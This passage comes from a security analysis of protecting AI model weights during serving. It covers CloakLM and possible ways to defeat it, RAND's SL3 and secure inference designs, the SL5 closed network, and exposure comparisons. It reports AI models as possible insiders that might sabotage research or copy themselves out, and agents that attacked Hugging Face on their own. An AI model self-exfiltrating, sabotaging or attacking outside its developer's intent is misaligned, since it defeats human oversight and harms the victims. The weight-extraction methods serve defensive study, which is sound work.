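- It fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless transfers, which slow down copying and make recordings harder to interpret.

The team added CloakLM to vLLM and PyTorch in about 300 lines of code and tested it on L40S GPUs with three open models of 8, 14 and 30 billion weights.

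| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in continuous stretches, 8-billion model | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Memory in continuous stretches, 14-billion model | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Rebuilding a model from copied memory in about eight hours | Up to 11 GB | Failed even at 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a classifier rebuilt from simulated PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Time to copy 48 GB from GPU memory | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

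The classifier chose between two categories, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of each forward pass, but its extra PCIe traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading. Jain and colleagues report this as about 1.1 seconds per GB, but their measurements fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights, or about half as much per GB if each weight takes two bytes. Even at the higher figure, the 1 TB example model would take only about 18 minutes longer to load, or a little over two minutes if its eight accelerators loaded in parallel.

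Each shuffle of the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues found that overall performance stayed stable with one shuffle every 1,500 forward passes. But the example machine runs 40 passes per second, so it would pause about every 38 seconds and lose roughly 4% of its time. Shuffling only once, at start-up, would avoid these repeated pauses.

### Would a better attack defeat CloakLM?

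The stated aim is to make rebuilding the model as expensive as training a new one. The tests show only that one method failed within about eight hours.

The TunnelS-based search through page orders depends on having few pieces to arrange. Without CloakLM, the pages form a few long runs, but with it even a 64 MB model consists of 32 separate pages, which have about 10³⁵ possible orders. No computer could try them all, but a thief who could work out the order from the pages themselves would not need to.

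Each page still holds about a million unaltered weights at two bytes each. If the model is derived from a public one, a thief could compare every page with every part of the public version. A 16 GB model with 8 billion weights has about 8,000 pages, so this would take about 64 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily. Liu and colleagues matched much smaller groups of weights even after ArrowCloak had rescaled, masked and reordered them. Matching CloakLM's pages should be easier, although Jain and colleagues did not test this.

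A model without a public relative would be harder to reassemble. The thief might sort pages by the typical size of their weights or by columns with unusually large values and then test one layer at a time instead of the whole model. It is unclear how well this would work.

A thief may also have a simpler way to recover the weights, because CloakLM fails against anyone who can read the page tables. GPUs can keep these tables in their own memory, where GPUBreach altered them. A thief who copied all of that memory might therefore get the page tables along with the scrambled pages.

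The protection against recording the PCIe link is also uncertain, because the team only simulated the Hermes attack. An attacker with real equipment might be able to separate the meaningless transfers from the weights.

Slower copying helps only if someone notices the theft. At a rate of 48 GB in eight minutes, a thief could copy an accelerator's 125 GB share of the example model in about 21 minutes, and the weights may stay in memory for weeks. CloakLM adds little enough overhead to be worth using on machines without a confidential mode, but it mainly protects against thieves who get only part of the memory or have little time to analyse it.

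## What would a facility built for secure serving look like?

Data centres designed to stop more capable attackers can serve fewer people, as three designs from 2026 illustrate. RAND's SL3 controls harden ordinary data centres and still allow a public service. The SL5 Task Force's draft disconnects the most dangerous models from the outside world, so that only the developer's own staff and systems can use them. RAND's secure inference data centre, which falls between the two, can answer outside requests, but only over narrow one-way links. RAND recommends it for a few special uses.

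### RAND's SL3 controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects companies to introduce them over six to twelve months, or about five to ten a week.

RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures. The catalogue's measures most relevant to serving govern which programs may run, who must approve sensitive actions and what data may leave. For instance, a rule that permits only listed programs would block a copying tool an intruder had installed on a host. It would not stop malicious code running inside the inference engine, because the engine is on the list. Requiring two people to approve each engine update would make it harder for a single dishonest employee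 to add such code.

Secure serving also depends on where weights are stored. RAND's 2024 description of SL3 calls for storing weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and a separate RAND list of controls for deployed models rules out keeping them on local devices. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said that AI companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

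Storing the weights in fewer places also means keeping fewer caches. A serving machine that keeps no local copy of the 1 TB example model must fetch it again after each restart, which takes at least 20 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. If 100 machines share that link after a power failure, the last one waits about 33 minutes. An operator may accept that delay, but the running machines still hold as many readable copies as before. RAND's 2024 security levels do not call for protecting those copies with confidential computing until SL4.

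When several companies serve a model, each has to apply the controls to its own machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft threat analysis from the US standards agency NIST, covers inference as well as training. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the draft divides responsibility among data-centre operators, tenants and model owners, but focuses mostly on the operators' duties. Wiley adds that the final version may end up in procurement rules and contracts, which would let a developer hold its suppliers to it.

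### The SL5 draft's closed network

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues starts with an air gap, meaning the protected network has no connection to any outside network. The protected network has no publicly accessible components, but it can span several buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, with encrypted links between them.

Within this network, weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights. These are physically separate groups of machines, unlike the enclaves of confidential computing, which are programs in protected memory. Each weight enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two of them directly. If a second site needs the example model, someone has to carry its 1 TB of weights there on an encrypted drive. These restrictions are a minor inconvenience for serving, because a replica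 needs only one or a few machines, but a serious problem for training across distant sites, because the machines have to exchange large amounts of data continually.

A researcher in the San Francisco office can still use the model without handling the weights. Their request travels to the enclave over the encrypted link, and the answer comes back under a hardware limit on outgoing data. Only reviewed and signed code may run inside the enclave, and nobody may write or test code there interactively. Experiments that the model designs run on confined machines elsewhere in the closed network. Thiergart and colleagues allow those machines to run code that people have not fully reviewed.

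The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret information:

- Entrances have two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.
- The rooms have no windows unless safety codes demand them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.
- Racks in the weight enclaves have metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Otherwise, an attacker nearby might learn secrets from the machines' electromagnetic emissions.
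- Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two of them must always be present.

This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip purchases, so it does not include everything SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues also do not settle how much shielding the racks need or whether a company can credibly certify its own building.

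### Why an answer needs a way out

A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Since the receiving side has no transmitter, no software flaw or stolen password can make it send anything back. This is a stronger guarantee than a firewall offers, because an attacker can reprogram a firewall.

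Ordinary internet connections don't work over a diode because they rely on the receiver to confirm each piece of data and request any that are missing. The sender instead has to add redundant data or send everything more than once, and it gets no confirmation that the message arrived.

If the only diode points towards the machines with the weights, neither the weights nor the model's answers can leave through the network. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) avoids this problem by running the model on the user's own terminal, which receives data through a diode or a broadcast and sends nothing out. The design, for which Srinivasan and Vasu have filed a provisional patent application, is meant to protect the user. It would not protect the weights of a closed model, because every customer would physically possess them.

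A remote service therefore needs a second diode for the answers. Using separate links forces all outgoing data through one point, where a simple device can enforce strict rules. Those rules provide most of the protection, because the two diodes alone would still let an attacker send instructions through the first and receive weights through the second. A diode running at 1 gigabit per second could carry the entire example model out in a little over two hours.

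### A request through RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines one-way links with separate zones and formally verified protocols for moving data between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input. It is practical mainly for small components, which is one reason RAND keeps features to a minimum and designs everything for a single purpose. The facility also has fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

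RAND's summary names these parts but not the steps of a request. The following is one way they could work together, using an emergency agency with 100 analysts as the customer:

1. An analyst sends a question to an outer zone, which checks their identity, rejects attachments and turns the text into tokens. The tokens take up about 2 kB.
2. An inbound diode carries the tokens to the inner zone. If they arrive damaged, the inner zone cannot ask for another copy, so the analyst has to try again.
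3. The inner zone holds the weights and runs the model. It generates a 500-token answer in about twelve seconds.
4. An outbound diode carries the answer to a release zone. A small verified device there lets through one answer per request, of at most 2 kB, and discards everything else.
5. The release zone returns the answer to the analyst.

If each analyst asks 50 questions a day, the facility releases at most 10 MB a day. At that rate, even an attacker who controlled every machine in the inner zone would need about 34 years to send out the example model, compressed to 125 GB, and an accomplice among the analysts to collect it. This bound holds only if the device's specification has no gaps, because a proof that the device follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are sufficient. The bound also doesn't cover someone who carries a drive out of the building.

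Other design choices may be harder for customers to accept. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), by a RAND researcher and a consultant, describes a design for an AI data centre that resists attacks by states. The design calls for custom equipment, fixed software, very few staff on site and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. Comer and Young first listed the losses to prevent, then removed every unnecessary step and feature, because they see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

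Tolerating delays can improve security. For example, the release zone could send all its answers at fixed times so that their timing revealed nothing. But interruptions are hard to reconcile with emergency response, one of the uses RAND recommends. Similarly, fixed software keeps attackers from installing a malicious update but makes it slower to repair a flaw in the inference engine.

### Users, lead times and costs

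The table compares the three designs. The row on users is an inference from the connections each design allows.

| | RAND's SL3 controls | SL5 draft | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organised criminals and insiders | The most capable states | The most capable states |
| Connection to the outside | Ordinary, with controls | None | Limited, with one-way links |
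| Software near the weights | Ordinary, with controls | Signed code only | Fixed |
| Possible users | The public | The developer's own staff and systems | Selected customers |
| Timetable | 6 to 12 months | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then activated within six months | Possible with today's technology, after detailed design and prototyping |

The two most ambitious designs seem to disagree about when such security will be possible. RAND says that developers can build its facility today with proven technology, although in 2024 it concluded that serving at SL5 needed further research. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time. Scope may explain part of the disagreement, because RAND's facility only runs finished models for a few users, whereas the SL5 network also has to support training and researchers' daily work. RAND's claim is also about the component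 technologies. It isn't evidence that a complete facility has worked, since RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

Neither the SL5 draft nor RAND's summaries give a construction cost, but idle hardware alone makes each answer from a small secure service much more expensive. The 100 analysts would receive 2.5 million tokens a day, which the example machine could generate in about three minutes at full load. DeepSeek's assumed rent implies a cost of $384 a day, so each answer would cost almost 8 cents, nearly 500 times as much as on a fully used machine. This is still cheap for an emergency agency. Guards, shielding and specialised equipment would probably cost much more than the accelerators.

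### Harden every site or restrict some models?

Bringing every site that serves a developer's models up to the highest security standard would quickly become expensive, even counting only staff. Keeping two cleared people in a building around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 full-time employees. Twenty-five sites would need at least 210 people for this one task, while two sites would need 17.

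Many existing sites may also be hard to upgrade. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, finds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. It predicts that companies will build many new data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and describes those sites as especially vulnerable. Hosting models on customers' premises makes security harder still, because the developer would have to hold a customer such as a bank to intelligence-grade building rules.

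The alternative is tiered deployment, in which a developer serves most models from ordinary hardened sites and keeps the most dangerous ones in a few special facilities. The SL5 draft takes this approach, applying its strictest rules only to "covered models", those above a capability threshold, and allowing lower-risk models to run outside the weight enclaves. If each machine carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk, as assumed earlier, a restricted model on ten machines would have a 0.1% chance of theft in a year, compared with 12% for a model on 1,250 machines. The comparison is rough, since a capable attacker would concentrate on those ten machines.

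Tiering helps only if it restricts where the weights are, not just who may use certain features. Suppose a developer offers a dangerous ability to a few approved customers and uses a filter to block it for everyone else. If both groups use the same weights, those weights are on every public serving machine, and a thief who copies them gets the ability without the filter. To reduce this exposure, the developer has to serve the public a different, less dangerous model.

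That is commercially awkward, because the most dangerous model is often also the most capable and the one customers most want. The draft also lets each developer choose its own threshold, and a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to set it high. An outside standard could limit that freedom. IAPS argues that governments could then write security into procurement and export rules, and companies could demonstrate their security to insurers and customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that the usual standards were not designed for training leading AI models, and recommends extending existing catalogues such as SP 800-53 instead of starting again.

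### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a developer that moved its best model to a closed network would lose all revenue from outside customers for that model. Thiergart and colleagues reply that their main case is a company close to automating AI research, which they think would gain more from using its models internally than from selling access. This is a forecast, and it fits poorly with the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. Their weaker claim, that developers should prepare so that they can activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, is easier to accept because it doesn't require giving up any sales now.

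Some critics worry more about the pace of research. Thiergart agrees that the strict separation of information in most secret US government programmes would make AI companies too unproductive, and that few engineers would move to a remote data centre. To address both concerns, the draft would let researchers work from city offices and run unreviewed experiments away from the weights. Work inside the enclaves would still become much slower, because every change to the code needs testing and a signature.

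Insiders are a harder problem. A private company has no access to the government's vetting sources, and Thiergart considers US security clearance too slow for the industry, which also employs many non-US citizens in technical roles. The draft proposes its own five clearance levels, with interviews and monitoring for the most sensitive jobs, but concedes that this may not be enough without government involvement. It also treats AI models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

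The most serious doubt is whether any defence can stop a determined state from stealing weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found neither existing data centres nor AI companies secure enough to do so. Purpose-built facilities could do better, but IAPS points out that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. It still considers weights unusually defensible, because a spy can't memorise a terabyte of data as they could an idea, and a file that large is difficult to move unnoticed.

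That reply is persuasive for theft over a network, where a cap on outgoing data makes larger weights harder to steal. It is less persuasive for theft by hand, because a 1 TB drive fits in a pocket. To prevent this, the draft relies on guards, paired staff and encrypted drives, all of which depend on people. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the top operations of the most capable states. Thiergart describes the minimum goal as making theft much more expensive. By that standard, the designs look worthwhile even if a state would eventually succeed.

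### What developers have committed to

None of the three designs binds a developer. The SL5 draft acknowledges OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but Thiergart and colleagues state that listed contributors do not necessarily endorse its contents. NIST (2026) put both the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 work on a workshop programme, but that doesn't make them official standards. The white paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) doesn't promise a deployment.

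Anthropic's existing limits on outbound traffic are more concrete. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. She called this her own estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. It predates RAND's SL3 controls by more than a year.

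## Is serving a wider exposure than training, research and storage?

Serving a popular model probably puts its weights on more machines, run by more companies, than training, research or storage does. But serving may not be where the weights are easiest to steal. Researchers often have direct access to them, and a copy from a single research server is as useful to a thief as a copy from a machine that serves the public.

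### Five measures of width

Whether one exposure is wider than another depends on what one counts. Five measures make the claim testable:

- **Readable copies:** how many complete plaintext copies are in memory at once.
- **Operators:** how many companies run the machines that hold those copies.
- **Time:** how long the weights stay readable in memory.
- **Untrusted input:** how much data from strangers reaches programs that run next to the weights.
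- **Direct access:** how many people and programs can read the weights themselves, as opposed to using the model.

A wide exposure gives thieves many opportunities, but the operator may guard each one well. Width is therefore not the same as risk.

RAND considered five environments in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, a public interface, and deployment by another organisation on its own premises. The last three are all serving, because in each an inference engine answers requests. Research includes fine-tuning, inspecting or modifying a trained model by staff. Storage covers checkpoints, backups and forgotten copies.

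The table compares these stages for a leading closed model. "Documented" means a company's statement or a published source supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how such systems usually work.

| Measure | Serving | Training | Research use | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | Hundreds or thousands (inferred) | Dozens, or more with reinforcement learning (inferred) | Probably few, but hard to track (inferred) | None, if every file is encrypted (inferred) |
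| Operators | Several (documented) | Often the developer and a few suppliers (inferred) | Mostly the developer, partly on rented machines (inferred) | The developer and its cloud providers (inferred) |
| Time in memory | A year or more for some models (documented) | Weeks or months, while the weights change (inferred) | Hours to months (inferred) | None while encrypted, though files may last for years (inferred) |
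| Untrusted input | Constant requests from the public (documented) | Text from public sources (documented) | Outside software packages (documented) | Little (inferred) |
| Direct access | Engine and drivers on every machine (documented); few people (inferred) | Training code and its engineers (inferred) | Researchers, through common tools (documented) | Whoever controls both the files and the keys (documented) |

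Training involves fewer copies of the model than serving, partly because each copy needs more memory. A common training method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software stores several other numbers with each weight. The example model, with a trillion weights, would need 16 TB, or 11 of the AMD machines. A fleet of 1,250 machines could therefore hold at most 113 copies during training, compared with 1,250 during serving. A thief who broke into one training machine would also get only about 9% of the model.

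Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, narrows the gap in exposure between serving and training. Many machines in such a training run only generate answers, often with an ordinary inference engine and a complete copy of the weights.

### Fixed weights on other companies' machines

Jain and colleagues argue that serving is the greater exposure. They say that during training the weights change continually and stay on a few closely managed clusters. The developer then copies the finished weights to rented accelerators in many places, where they stay in memory for long periods. Training clusters also tend to use more uniform hardware, which makes them easier to configure securely.

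This argument is convincing about the number of copies and how long they last, although Jain and colleagues measure neither. It is weaker about who owns the hardware. According to the newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic both trains and deploys its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, so training can depend on other companies' hardware too. Serving may not even involve the most machines, since most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the company's stock-market filing. But many of those research machines probably run smaller experimental models.

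Served weights never change, which also distinguishes serving from training but not from research or storage. The weights are just as fixed when a researcher loads the finished model or someone finds an old backup of it. Even in training, the weights usually change little late in the run, so a checkpoint from a few days before the end would be nearly as useful as the final model.

A better reason to worry about serving is that the public has to be able to reach it. RAND notes that a commercial interface has to be online almost all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate the model. A training cluster, by contrast, can refuse every connection from outside the company.

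### Research needs more flexible access

A serving machine has a predictable job: it takes in text and sends out tokens. RAND suggests restricting production inference to that job. The service doesn't need anyone to log in and look at individual weights.

Researchers' needs are harder to predict. Someone who studies how a model represents a concept may want to read a layer's weights, change a few of them and run the model again. Thiergart and colleagues list this kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, among the tasks that require direct access to the weights. Their draft bans interactive coding near the most sensitive models, so a few minutes' work could take days.

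It is also hard to tell which research code is safe. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. It looks harmless, but a program can call it a trillion times and collect the whole model. A function that lets researchers choose how to score the model's outputs can also leak weights if the scores are designed to reveal them. RAND warned in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, gave users full access to the weights.

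RAND proposed two main ways to give researchers more freedom at SL3. They could use an isolated network, where they can read the weights but cannot take any electronic device out. Or they could run any code on a server that limits how much data each researcher can take out, for example to 1 GB a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than ten years to take the example model, even compressed to 125 GB. If the holders of all 50 accounts that RAND suggests worked together, or one attacker controlled every account, it would take about ten weeks.

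The same proposal would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code under an output limit, 50 work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The actual numbers at leading developers may be very different. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

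Research systems also use outside software. RAND describes an attack on early test versions of PyTorch in which a malicious package replaced one that PyTorch depended on and extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it. Researchers are probably more likely than serving teams to install test versions, because they want new features quickly and their crashes affect fewer people.

Serving can be less predictable than this comparison suggests. Engineers often rewrite inference engines to make them faster, and flaws in several engines could have let someone run code by sending a request. The operator has to enforce the narrow interface, and the public can test it for weaknesses at any time. An outsider who wants a research copy of the weights must first get into the company's network, recruit an employee or tamper with software that researchers use.

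### One stolen copy is enough

A thief needs only one copy, so the easiest route matters more than the number of routes. RAND warns that a developer who secures everything else can still lose the weights through an extra copy, such as a forgotten checkpoint or a researcher's temporary file. It cites Uber, whose attackers took user data from backups in a less secure environment outside the live service.

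Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 12% through serving, as in the earlier example of 1,250 machines, and 30% through a loosely guarded research cluster. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 38%. Halving the risk from serving lowers this combined chance to 34%, while halving the risk from research lowers it to 25%. The developer should therefore secure the research cluster first, even though it may hold only a few copies.

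The number of routes still matters, because the more there are, the weaker the weakest one is likely to be. Every new operator therefore helps an attacker who can look for the worst-run site. If every site has a 4% chance of a serious mistake in its defences, a model at two sites has about an 8% chance of at least one such mistake, and a model at 25 sites has about a 64% chance.

Brown and colleagues' study of weight theft through a server's outgoing traffic cannot show which route is easiest, because it assumes the attacker already controls the server. It also excludes insiders who could copy the weights to a USB drive.

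The easiest route also depends on which model the thief wants. A new model may spend months in training and testing before release, and public serving does not expose its weights during that time. Thiergart and colleagues expect these internal models to become more valuable as AI takes over more research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also recommends starting with internal models, and puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3.

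A shift to internal use would not necessarily reduce the number of readable copies of the weights, because a developer whose models do much of its research still has to serve those models to its own systems, possibly on thousands of machines. But fewer outside companies would run the machines, and the public could not send requests to them. The expected shift therefore weakens the case for treating public serving as the main exposure more than it weakens the case for worrying about serving in general.

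### Leaks and break-ins on the public record

RAND's count of one or arguably two irreversible leaks by 2024 refers to Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral. Meta gave the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for access, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a Mistral model that reportedly performed almost as well as GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access.

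In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into a serving system. The LLaMA leak is evidence of the danger of sharing weights for research. The Mistral leak is closer to evidence of the danger of letting customers host a model, especially on hardware that lets them read the weights.

Insiders have also taken other secrets from AI companies. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The case shows that an employee can remove valuable material, but documents are much smaller than a terabyte of weights.

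RAND reports that flaws in Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, allowed attackers to compromise models, access sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Companies use Ray for both training and serving, so the case does not show which is more exposed.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* calls this the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and carried out an entire attack on its own, outside its developer's intentions. That description does not establish whether the agents gained access to any private model.

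### Why the record cannot settle the question

Public leaks are much easier to count than secret thefts. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the weights for anyone to download. A state or competitor that stole a closed model would have good reason to use it in secret, and the developer might never notice because the original weights would still be in place.

Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that such intrusions often go undiscovered for years. Counting known incidents therefore underestimates the most capable attackers. It may also distort the comparison between serving and research if one is better logged or has stricter rules for reporting break-ins.

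Even a complete record with no thefts would be weak evidence of safety. Five developers over three years is only 15 company-years. If each developer had a 10% chance of losing its weights in any given year, there would still be about a 21% chance of no thefts in that time. Hosting leading closed models on customers' premises is also so new that past incidents are little guide to its risks.

Direct tests would be more informative. At SL4, RAND recommends that developers regularly try to steal their own weights, using both automated and manual methods. If the same team tried this on a developer's serving, training, research and storage systems, with the same time and budget for each, the results would show which route was easiest at that company.
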